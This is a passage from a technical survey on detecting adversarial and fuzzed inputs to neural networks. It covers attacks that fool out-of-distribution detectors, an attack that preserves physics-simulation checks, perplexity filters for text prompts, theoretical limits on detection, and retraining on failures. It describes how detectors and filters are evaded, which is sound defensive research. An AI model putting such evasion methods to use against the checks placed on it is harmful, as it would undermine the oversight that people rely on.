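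The attack also worked against detectors that check one image at a time, although Kaya and colleagues had not adapted it to any of them. They set each detector to catch 95 percent of adversarial images and measured how many ordinary images it wrongly flagged. Random guessing at that setting would flag 95 percent of ordinary images.

| What the detector examines | Wrongly flagged, ordinary gradient attack | Wrongly flagged, new attack |
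|---|---|---|
| Estimated density in the last hidden layer | 40% | 95% |
| Likelihood under a separate model for each category | 34% | 92% |
| How noise affects the network's outputs | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbors in many layers | 83% | 90% |

Inputs that each pass as ordinary can still form an unusual batch. An older attack matches every adversarial image to one randomly chosen ordinary image in a single layer of the network. It works well against detectors that check one input at a time, but on most layers, MMD tests detected more than 60 percent of its batches of 100 images.

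In a further experiment, Kaya and colleagues altered photographs of house numbers so that a detector would accept them as images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. They changed each pixel by at most 0.01. This raised the detector's error rate at the usual setting from 19 percent to 95 percent, the rate expected from guessing. The altered pictures still showed house numbers, so they were not plausible draws from CIFAR-10. An input can therefore match the data in a network's features and still be far outside the data distribution.

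### Out-of-distribution detectors under attack

Many detectors are designed to catch unfamiliar inputs in general, and their makers often do not test them on attacks. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 detectors that developers can add to a classifier after training. The detectors judged one image at a time, and the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector.

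The table shows the AUC of four detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the network's boundary between two labels. The patch attack can alter a small square of the image by any amount, so people can see the change.

| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
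| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| The classifier's confidence | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Against projected gradient descent, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 0.06, meaning they nearly always rated an adversarial image as more ordinary than a real one. Many of these detectors treat weak or uncertain outputs as a warning sign, but this attack keeps altering the image after the label has changed, until the network is very confident in the wrong label.

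A defender who expected this attack could reverse the rule and flag images that look too ordinary. That would not help against DeepFool, which stops close to the decision boundary. All 16 detectors had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.65 on DeepFool's images.

The Mahalanobis detector distinguished one attack from clean inputs almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on two others. Lorenz and colleagues credit the two Mahalanobis methods with partial success and cite earlier work that attributes this to the methods' use of covariance. The results also vary by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the plain Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.84 against projected gradient descent and 0.80 against DeepFool. A developer who tested it on only one attack and one dataset could misjudge it.

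### Newer detectors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, tried to improve the Mahalanobis detector by estimating the covariance matrix more carefully, because a few corrupted training examples can distort an ordinary estimate. One version of their method uses only a subset of the data, chosen to have the least overall spread. Another discards individual feature values instead of whole examples. Both give each category its own covariance matrix but let the matrices share part of their structure.

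The resulting detector judges single inputs and was tested against attacks that did not take it into account. On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat older detectors against the fast gradient sign method and a repeated version of it. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their covariance estimates became unstable with so many features and categories. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per category, and the standard method partly avoids this problem by using one covariance matrix for all categories.

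A very different detector, TRAIT, uses the history of the classifier's training. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, save a copy of the network after each pass through the training data, which gives about 100 copies in their main example. For a new input, the detector works like this:

1. It takes the final network's answer as a stand-in for the correct label, which nobody knows.
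2. It calculates how far each saved copy's output is from that answer, which gives a sequence of errors.
3. It compresses the sequence to remove noise and uses a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the errors fluctuate at different rates.
4. It compares the result with those for ordinary inputs and flags the new input if it is too unusual.

TRAIT needs no examples of attacks. In tests with 12 attacks on images, text and audio, it detected more than 97 percent of adversarial inputs while rejecting 1 percent of ordinary ones. The attackers had full access to the final network but not to the earlier saved copies. An attack tuned to the final network may affect those copies differently, which could be why TRAIT can detect it from the sequence.

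The same work shows how much a two-dimensional plot depends on what researchers choose to plot. The original error sequences for adversarial and ordinary images overlapped heavily, but they formed two clearly separate groups after the Fourier transform.

Gao and colleagues also report that TRAIT withstood attackers who had the saved copies. Independent tests would make this more convincing, because Kaya and colleagues defeated three detectors whose makers had also tested them against informed attackers and claimed that they were secure. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, most alarms would be false if only one input in 1,000 were adversarial.

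### Why a trained detector can find what standard checks miss

Particle physicists often train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. To check the simulation, they compare the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called CONSERVAttack to find errors that these checks would miss.

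The attack uses the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each feature of a simulated collision. It then tries changes of many sizes and applies the one that least disturbs the feature's histogram and the table of correlations for the whole dataset. It normally stops changing a collision once the classifier misclassifies it.

In a task separating Higgs boson events from background using 30 features, the attack changed the classifier's answer in 89 percent of cases. The histograms hardly changed, and the correlation table changed by less than 20 percent relative to its overall size. Bechtle and colleagues judged the match from plots, without a formal significance test, so a stricter check might have detected a difference.

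They then trained a second network to detect whether an individual event had been altered. They tested it on attacks against other copies of the classifier, trained from different random starting points. The attackers did not try to evade the detector. Without the detector, about 70 percent of the altered events fooled the classifier. After the detector removed the events it flagged, 5 to 8 percent did.

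A detector can sometimes tell altered events from ordinary ones even when their histograms and correlations match, because these describe only one or two features at a time. Suppose three features can each be +1 or −1, and the first two are random. The third is always the product of the first two in ordinary events and the opposite of that product in altered events. In both groups, each feature is +1 half the time and every correlation is zero. But the product of all three features is always +1 in ordinary events and −1 in altered ones, so a detector that learns this rule makes no mistakes.

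The two groups in this example also match on any other measure that compares two features at a time. This may explain another result from Bechtle and colleagues, who repeated the Higgs attack while preserving distance correlation, a measure that also captures nonlinear relationships between pairs of features. The attack fooled the classifier less often, but a trained detector separated these events from ordinary ones about as well as it did for the original attack with the same number of examples.

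The standard checks also allow large changes to individual events, as long as the changes cancel out. If two events swap their values of one feature, that feature's histogram stays the same, but each event may now contain a very unlikely combination of values.

The detector also had the advantage of labeled examples of the attack, and its accuracy improved steadily as the researchers gave it more. A lack of examples may partly explain why Pang and colleagues' classifier reached an AUC of only 0.54 on dominating inputs.

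In a second physics task, a setting strict enough to catch most attacks also made the detector wrongly flag about a fifth of unaltered events. It did almost as well on real collisions, which were not in its training data. Several separately trained detectors flagged the same unaltered events more often than chance would explain.

CONSERVAttack and the Statistical Indistinguishability Attack had different results partly because they matched different properties. CONSERVAttack preserved a limited set of summaries, leaving many other differences for a detector to find. The Statistical Indistinguishability Attack matched the overall distribution of a network's features, and the detectors used those same features. Kaya and colleagues' tests do not show whether a separate network, trained on many altered images, could have detected this attack from the pixels.

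### How far the results apply to fuzzed inputs

Most of these attacks follow gradients toward a wrong answer and do not use a coverage signal to choose what to mutate next, so they are not fuzzers. CONSERVAttack comes closest to fuzzing because it tries many candidate changes and keeps the least conspicuous one.

Fuzzers that add random noise should be easier to detect than the gradient attacks, since they usually need much larger changes to cause a failure. Fuzzers such as DeepHunter, which blur or rotate images, are also likely to produce batches that differ clearly from the original data. In Grosse and colleagues' test, the MMD was higher for blurred digits than for any of the attacks. But a detector that reacts to blur will also react to harmless blurred images, so it may not help much in finding the ones that cause errors.

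The very low AUCs against projected gradient descent probably do not apply to DeepHunter. It sets a mutant aside as soon as the network misclassifies it, so it does not increase the network's confidence in the mistake. In this respect the failures it finds may be more like DeepFool's, although DeepHunter's steps are much coarser and can overshoot the decision boundary.

A fuzzer can also take a detector into account without using gradients, by checking each mutant's score and keeping those that look ordinary. Dola and colleagues similarly added a VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, although their search followed gradients. A fuzzer that selects among random changes would probably need many more attempts to match a batch as closely as Kaya and colleagues did, but their attack provides no estimate of how many.

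### Perplexity filters for text

For text, the counterpart of density is perplexity, which measures how surprising a passage is to a language model. The model reads the passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives the probability of each token after the ones before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. In a string of random characters, each token might have a probability of 1 in 5,000, which gives a perplexity of 5,000. A longer text is almost always less probable, so the formula divides by N to make passages of different lengths comparable.

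A perplexity filter scores one prompt at a time and rejects it if its perplexity is above a threshold. Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short garbled passage. If 90 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the other 10 have a perplexity of 5,000, the prompt's perplexity is only about 35. A filter can reduce this problem by also scoring short stretches separately.

A filter that rejects text a language model predicts poorly catches gibberish more easily than fluent mutated prompts, which the model predicts about as well as ordinary writing. The filter can also reject harmless but unusual prompts, such as those that contain computer code, rare names or a language that was uncommon in the model's training data.

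The choice of threshold can matter as much as the score. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a related score, the likelihood of a text under a language model, could tell AI-written answers from human ones. Its AUC was 0.84 for answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 0.70 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the threshold used in the test, it flagged 99.8 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers as AI-written, but also 98.5 percent of the human answers.

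## Why distribution checks have limits, and what can replace them

A better detector might pass a test that another one fails, but some limits apply to every detector of a given kind, under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### How far apart the two distributions are

Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs and Q the distribution of fuzzed ones, with densities p and q. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs A:

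TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

If A is the set of inputs that a detector flags, Q(A) is its true-positive rate (the share of fuzzed inputs it catches) and P(A) is its false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes how researchers applied this bound to detectors of AI-written text. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) shows equivalently that the smallest possible sum of a test's two error rates is 1 − TV. More computing power or training data can't overcome the bound, which also limits the AUC to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.07, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs can catch at most 12 percent of fuzzed ones, and its AUC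 is at most 0.57.

Batches are easier to tell apart because small differences add up. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over draws from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Pinsker's inequality, which *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists among its standard tools, relates it to total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

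For n independent inputs, the total divergence is n × KL. With 0.01 nats per input, the bound is √0.005, or about 0.07, for one input and √0.5, or about 0.71, for 100. At 200 inputs it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. A different bound, √(1 − e^(−n × KL)), is still 0.93 at 200 inputs.

The true distance may be smaller than these upper limits. For example, a fuzzer that shifts one normally distributed feature by 0.14 standard deviations creates a divergence of 0.01 nats. The exact total variation distance is 0.06 for one input and 0.52 for 100 inputs.

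*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a tester can detect even a small difference between P and Q with enough inputs. If TV is δ for one input, the probability of some set A is δ higher under Q than under P. A tester can count how many inputs in a batch fall in A and flag the batch if the count is closer to the number expected under Q. Each kind of error then has a probability of at most e^(−nδ²/2), where n is the number of inputs. With δ at 0.07 and 1,000 inputs, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by at least about 0.83. However, the tester has to know A, and the inputs have to be independent, which mutants of the same seed are not.

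The total variation bound can still leave room to detect a model's errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 percent of ordinary inputs, and a fuzzer outputs only inputs that the classifier mislabels. If A is the set of all mislabeled inputs, Q(A) is 1 and P(A) is 0.01, so TV is at least 0.99. A nearly perfect detector therefore exists in principle, even if every fuzzed input looks ordinary. But to use A, the detector would need the correct labels.

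The same reasoning applies to the dominating inputs of Pang and colleagues. Only 0.87 percent of unaltered left halves of MNIST digits dominated at the 95 percent threshold, whereas all the successful attacks did, so the TV between the two distributions was again about 0.99 or higher. Their classifier's AUC of 0.54 on raw inputs therefore doesn't show that the distributions were close.

### Dense, typical and ordinary inputs

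A detector trained only on ordinary data often flags inputs with low probability density. But in many dimensions, the points with the highest density can be very unusual. For example, a normal distribution with 784 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has its highest density at the origin, where it is about 10^170 times that of a typical sample. Yet samples lie about √784 = 28 away from the origin, nearly all of them between 26 and 30.

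Samples rarely fall near the center because the region there has so little volume. A thin shell at distance 14 from the center has a density about 10^128 times as high as a shell of the same thickness at distance 28, but its volume is about 10^236 times smaller. If the origin represents a plain gray image, a detector that flags only low densities will accept that image with the best possible score, even though the distribution would almost never produce it.

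Density models trained on real images make similar mistakes. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, which computes an image's density exactly, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits and photographs of house numbers 2.39, so the model gave the house numbers a much higher density. A model trained on clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher density (1.83 bits) than clothing (2.96 bits). The researchers found the same pattern with VAEs and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

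A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed a test that flags a batch of inputs if its average log density is too far above or below the average for the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1 percent of ordinary batches.

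The test fails when two collections have similar densities. PixelCNN gave clothing and a collection of printed letters almost the same range of densities, and the test flagged only 1 percent of batches of 25 letters. An MMD test that used more information from the same model flagged every batch. In the normal distribution above, for example, a point with one feature at 28 and the other 783 at 0 has a typical density, although one feature is 28 standard deviations from its mean. A fuzzer could similarly hide an unusual change in one part of an image by making another part more ordinary.

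Better density models would not fully solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a feature x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so values near 0 are the least dense. If a tester records x⁴ instead, the density becomes 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), and the same values are now the densest. No information is lost, because x can be recovered from x⁴, but a density threshold now flags values near 1 instead of values near 0.

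Le Lan and Dinh prove that for continuous data with a positive density everywhere, a reversible recoding can produce almost any ranking of the points by density. With two or more features, a recoding can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution, which also defeats typicality tests. The success of a density check therefore depends on how the tester represents the data, a choice that researchers rarely justify. However, the recodings in these proofs are contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that density fails on ordinary pixels.

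The ratio q(x)/p(x) avoids this dependence because recoding changes both densities by the same factor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) shows with a simple example why p alone isn't enough. Ordinary values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Flagging values with low density under a perfect model of the ordinary data catches values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92. To choose the better rule, the tester has to know something about the outliers or, in fuzzing, about the fuzzer.

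A better choice of features can still make ordinary outliers easy to detect. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested how well different scores separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. Likelihood under a diffusion model had an AUC of only 0.091, which means it usually ranked the house numbers as more typical than the CIFAR-10 images. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the features of the pretrained image network DINOv3, had an AUC between 0.983 and 0.997 without using category labels. But nobody had altered the house numbers to evade the detector, unlike the inputs in Kaya and colleagues' experiment.

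### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a detector that separates fuzzed and ordinary inputs fairly well can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) notes that in most real settings, the probability of an anomaly is only slightly above zero. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 90 percent of attacks but also flags 5 percent of ordinary inputs, only about 1.8 percent of its alarms are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about 0.09 percent of ordinary inputs.

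A second check on the flagged inputs helps if its errors are independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave 810 attacks and about 2,500 ordinary inputs flagged per million, raising the share of alarms that are attacks to 24 percent. Bechtle and colleagues found that separately trained detectors can wrongly flag the same inputs, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

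Testing inputs in batches does not remove the problem. If a fraction *a* of the inputs is fuzzed, the total variation distance between the mixture and ordinary data is *a* times the distance between fuzzed inputs and ordinary data. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the mixture's distance from ordinary data is at most 0.001 per input, however unusual the attacks are.

The calculation assumes that attacks are scattered among ordinary traffic. But an attacker who runs a fuzzer against the deployed model may have to submit thousands of related mutants. A defender who groups inputs by sender would then find a much higher share of attacks in the attacker's traffic than in traffic overall.

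### From robust detection to robust classification

Detecting the inputs that a classifier mislabels seems to require much of the knowledge needed to label them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a precise version of this for attacks of limited size.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Suppose a detector has an error rate of α on ordinary inputs and is not robust on a share β of them. Then there is a classifier that cannot reject inputs, has an error rate of at most α on ordinary inputs, and fails to be robust on at most a share β of them when altered versions are limited to distance ε/2.

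Tramèr constructs this classifier from the detector. Given a possibly altered input x̂, it works like this:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at x, and x̂ lies within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 must succeed, because x is close enough and the detector accepts it. Any accepted input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. Since the detector is robust at x, the label must be correct.

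The construction needs no more training data than the detector, but it may need an impractical amount of computation. For a neural network, step 2 can require searching a high-dimensional region, and no efficient method guarantees success. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fast robust detector could exist even if no fast robust classifier does. Tramèr doubts that extra computation alone would help much, because current robust classifiers seem to be limited by data. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained classifiers can already resist attacks on all the training images, but they do much worse on new ones.

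Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then available. One detector's reported results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75 percent accuracy against attacks with an L2 distance of up to 1.45, while the best known classifier reached 30 percent. Most of the detectors had been tested only on fixed attacks, which do not show how a detector would handle the worst attack within the distance limit.

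For the same reason, the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector for one known fuzzer. It also has little bearing on blur or rotation, which can change an image by a large pixel distance. A distance limit large enough to include these changes may also include images with other correct labels, and then no classifier or detector can be robust.

### Checking whether an answer survives small changes

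Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a robust classifier can be used to build a robust detector. The detector rejects an input if it finds a version within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier is robust to changes of up to ε/2, the detector is robust to changes of up to ε. The detector can reject an image that looks ordinary, because it does not compare the input with the training data.

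However, the detector also rejects ordinary inputs near the boundary between two labels, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. The search is practical for some classifiers because they come with a way to prove that the label stays the same within a set distance. One such classifier had a proven accuracy of 39 percent on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. A detector built from it could handle changes twice as large, but it would correctly label only about 39 percent of ordinary images and reject or mislabel the rest.

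Another check, which takes less computation, is to add random noise to an image and see whether the model's answer changes. If the image has barely crossed a flat boundary, as many of DeepHunter's failures may have, about half of the noisy copies will land back on the original side. But an attack can push an image further past the boundary, and random noise then rarely changes the answer back, for the same reason that it rarely causes failures.

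Some fuzzers are designed to find failures that are stable in this way. In *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) make slightly altered copies of a failing image and average the probability that the network assigns to the same wrong label across them. They call this average contextual confidence. In their illustration, two failures have identical outputs, but one has a contextual confidence of 0.57 and the other 0.82. Their fuzzer, Clover, favors failures with higher contextual confidence, which would probably pass a random-noise check more often.

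In vertical federated learning, the coordinator could run a similar check by pairing a suspicious input from one participant with several records from the other and seeing whether the prediction ever changes. This directly tests for domination, whatever the input looks like, but it requires extra predictions and the other participant's cooperation. It would also flag ordinary inputs that dominate, which were common in the Credit dataset.

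### Retraining on fuzzed inputs

Developers can also add the failures to the training data with their correct labels and retrain the model so that fewer fuzzed inputs cause errors. This doesn't require judging whether each failure is in-distribution.

In *HDTest*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021) tried this on an unusual digit classifier that encodes each image as a very long list of 1s and −1s. The classifier adds up the lists for each digit's training images to form a reference list, then assigns a new image to the digit whose reference list is most similar. Their fuzzer adds noise to the image or shifts it, then keeps the three altered images least similar to the reference list for the original answer. This guidance made the fuzzer about 12 percent faster than unguided fuzzing.

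Ma and colleagues generated 1,000 failures, retrained the classifier on some of them and tested it on the rest. The attacks' success rate fell by more than 20 percent. Because the test images had all fooled the original classifier, almost four in five may still fool the retrained one. Ma and colleagues do not report accuracy on ordinary digits after retraining, so it is unknown whether retraining reduced it. They also did not run the fuzzer again on the retrained classifier to see how easily it could find new failures.

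A network can memorize the failures it was retrained on, so testing it on them again is misleading. Wang, Wei and colleagues instead measure robustness with a separate set of altered images. They designed Clover to find failures that improve this measure when the network is retrained on them. Suppose Clover is working on a picture of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog when altered. Clover looks for other cats whose altered versions the network also labels as dogs. It takes the difference between each altered version and its original, adds it to the current image, and then follows the gradient to produce a new failure.

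Retraining on the failures Clover found improved robustness by 48 to 100 percent more than retraining on RobOT's, and by 67 to 129 percent more than retraining on ADAPT's. These percentages compare improvements, so a rise of four percentage points instead of two would count as 100 percent more. Choosing failures by contextual confidence gave an improvement 11 to 18 percent larger than choosing at random, while RobOT's selection rule did about as well as random choice in these tests. Much of the benefit of retraining may therefore come from having many failures to learn from, whichever ones developers choose.

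Retraining can also do harm, as it did in the FuzzInsight experiments when the failures came from a narrow group of seeds. It can teach the model mistakes if the labels are wrong, for example when a fuzzer has turned a 5 into a readable 1 and the developers still label it as a 5.

Some developers instead train a model to reject unusual inputs or to be uncertain about them, but they must again guess what those inputs will look like. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra category for everything else. The network learned to reject bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but it could not reliably reject hamsters and mice. In another test, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about images from outside its categories. This improved detection of such images in most of the collections they tried, but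 accuracy on altered images from the original categories fell by more than 10 percent.
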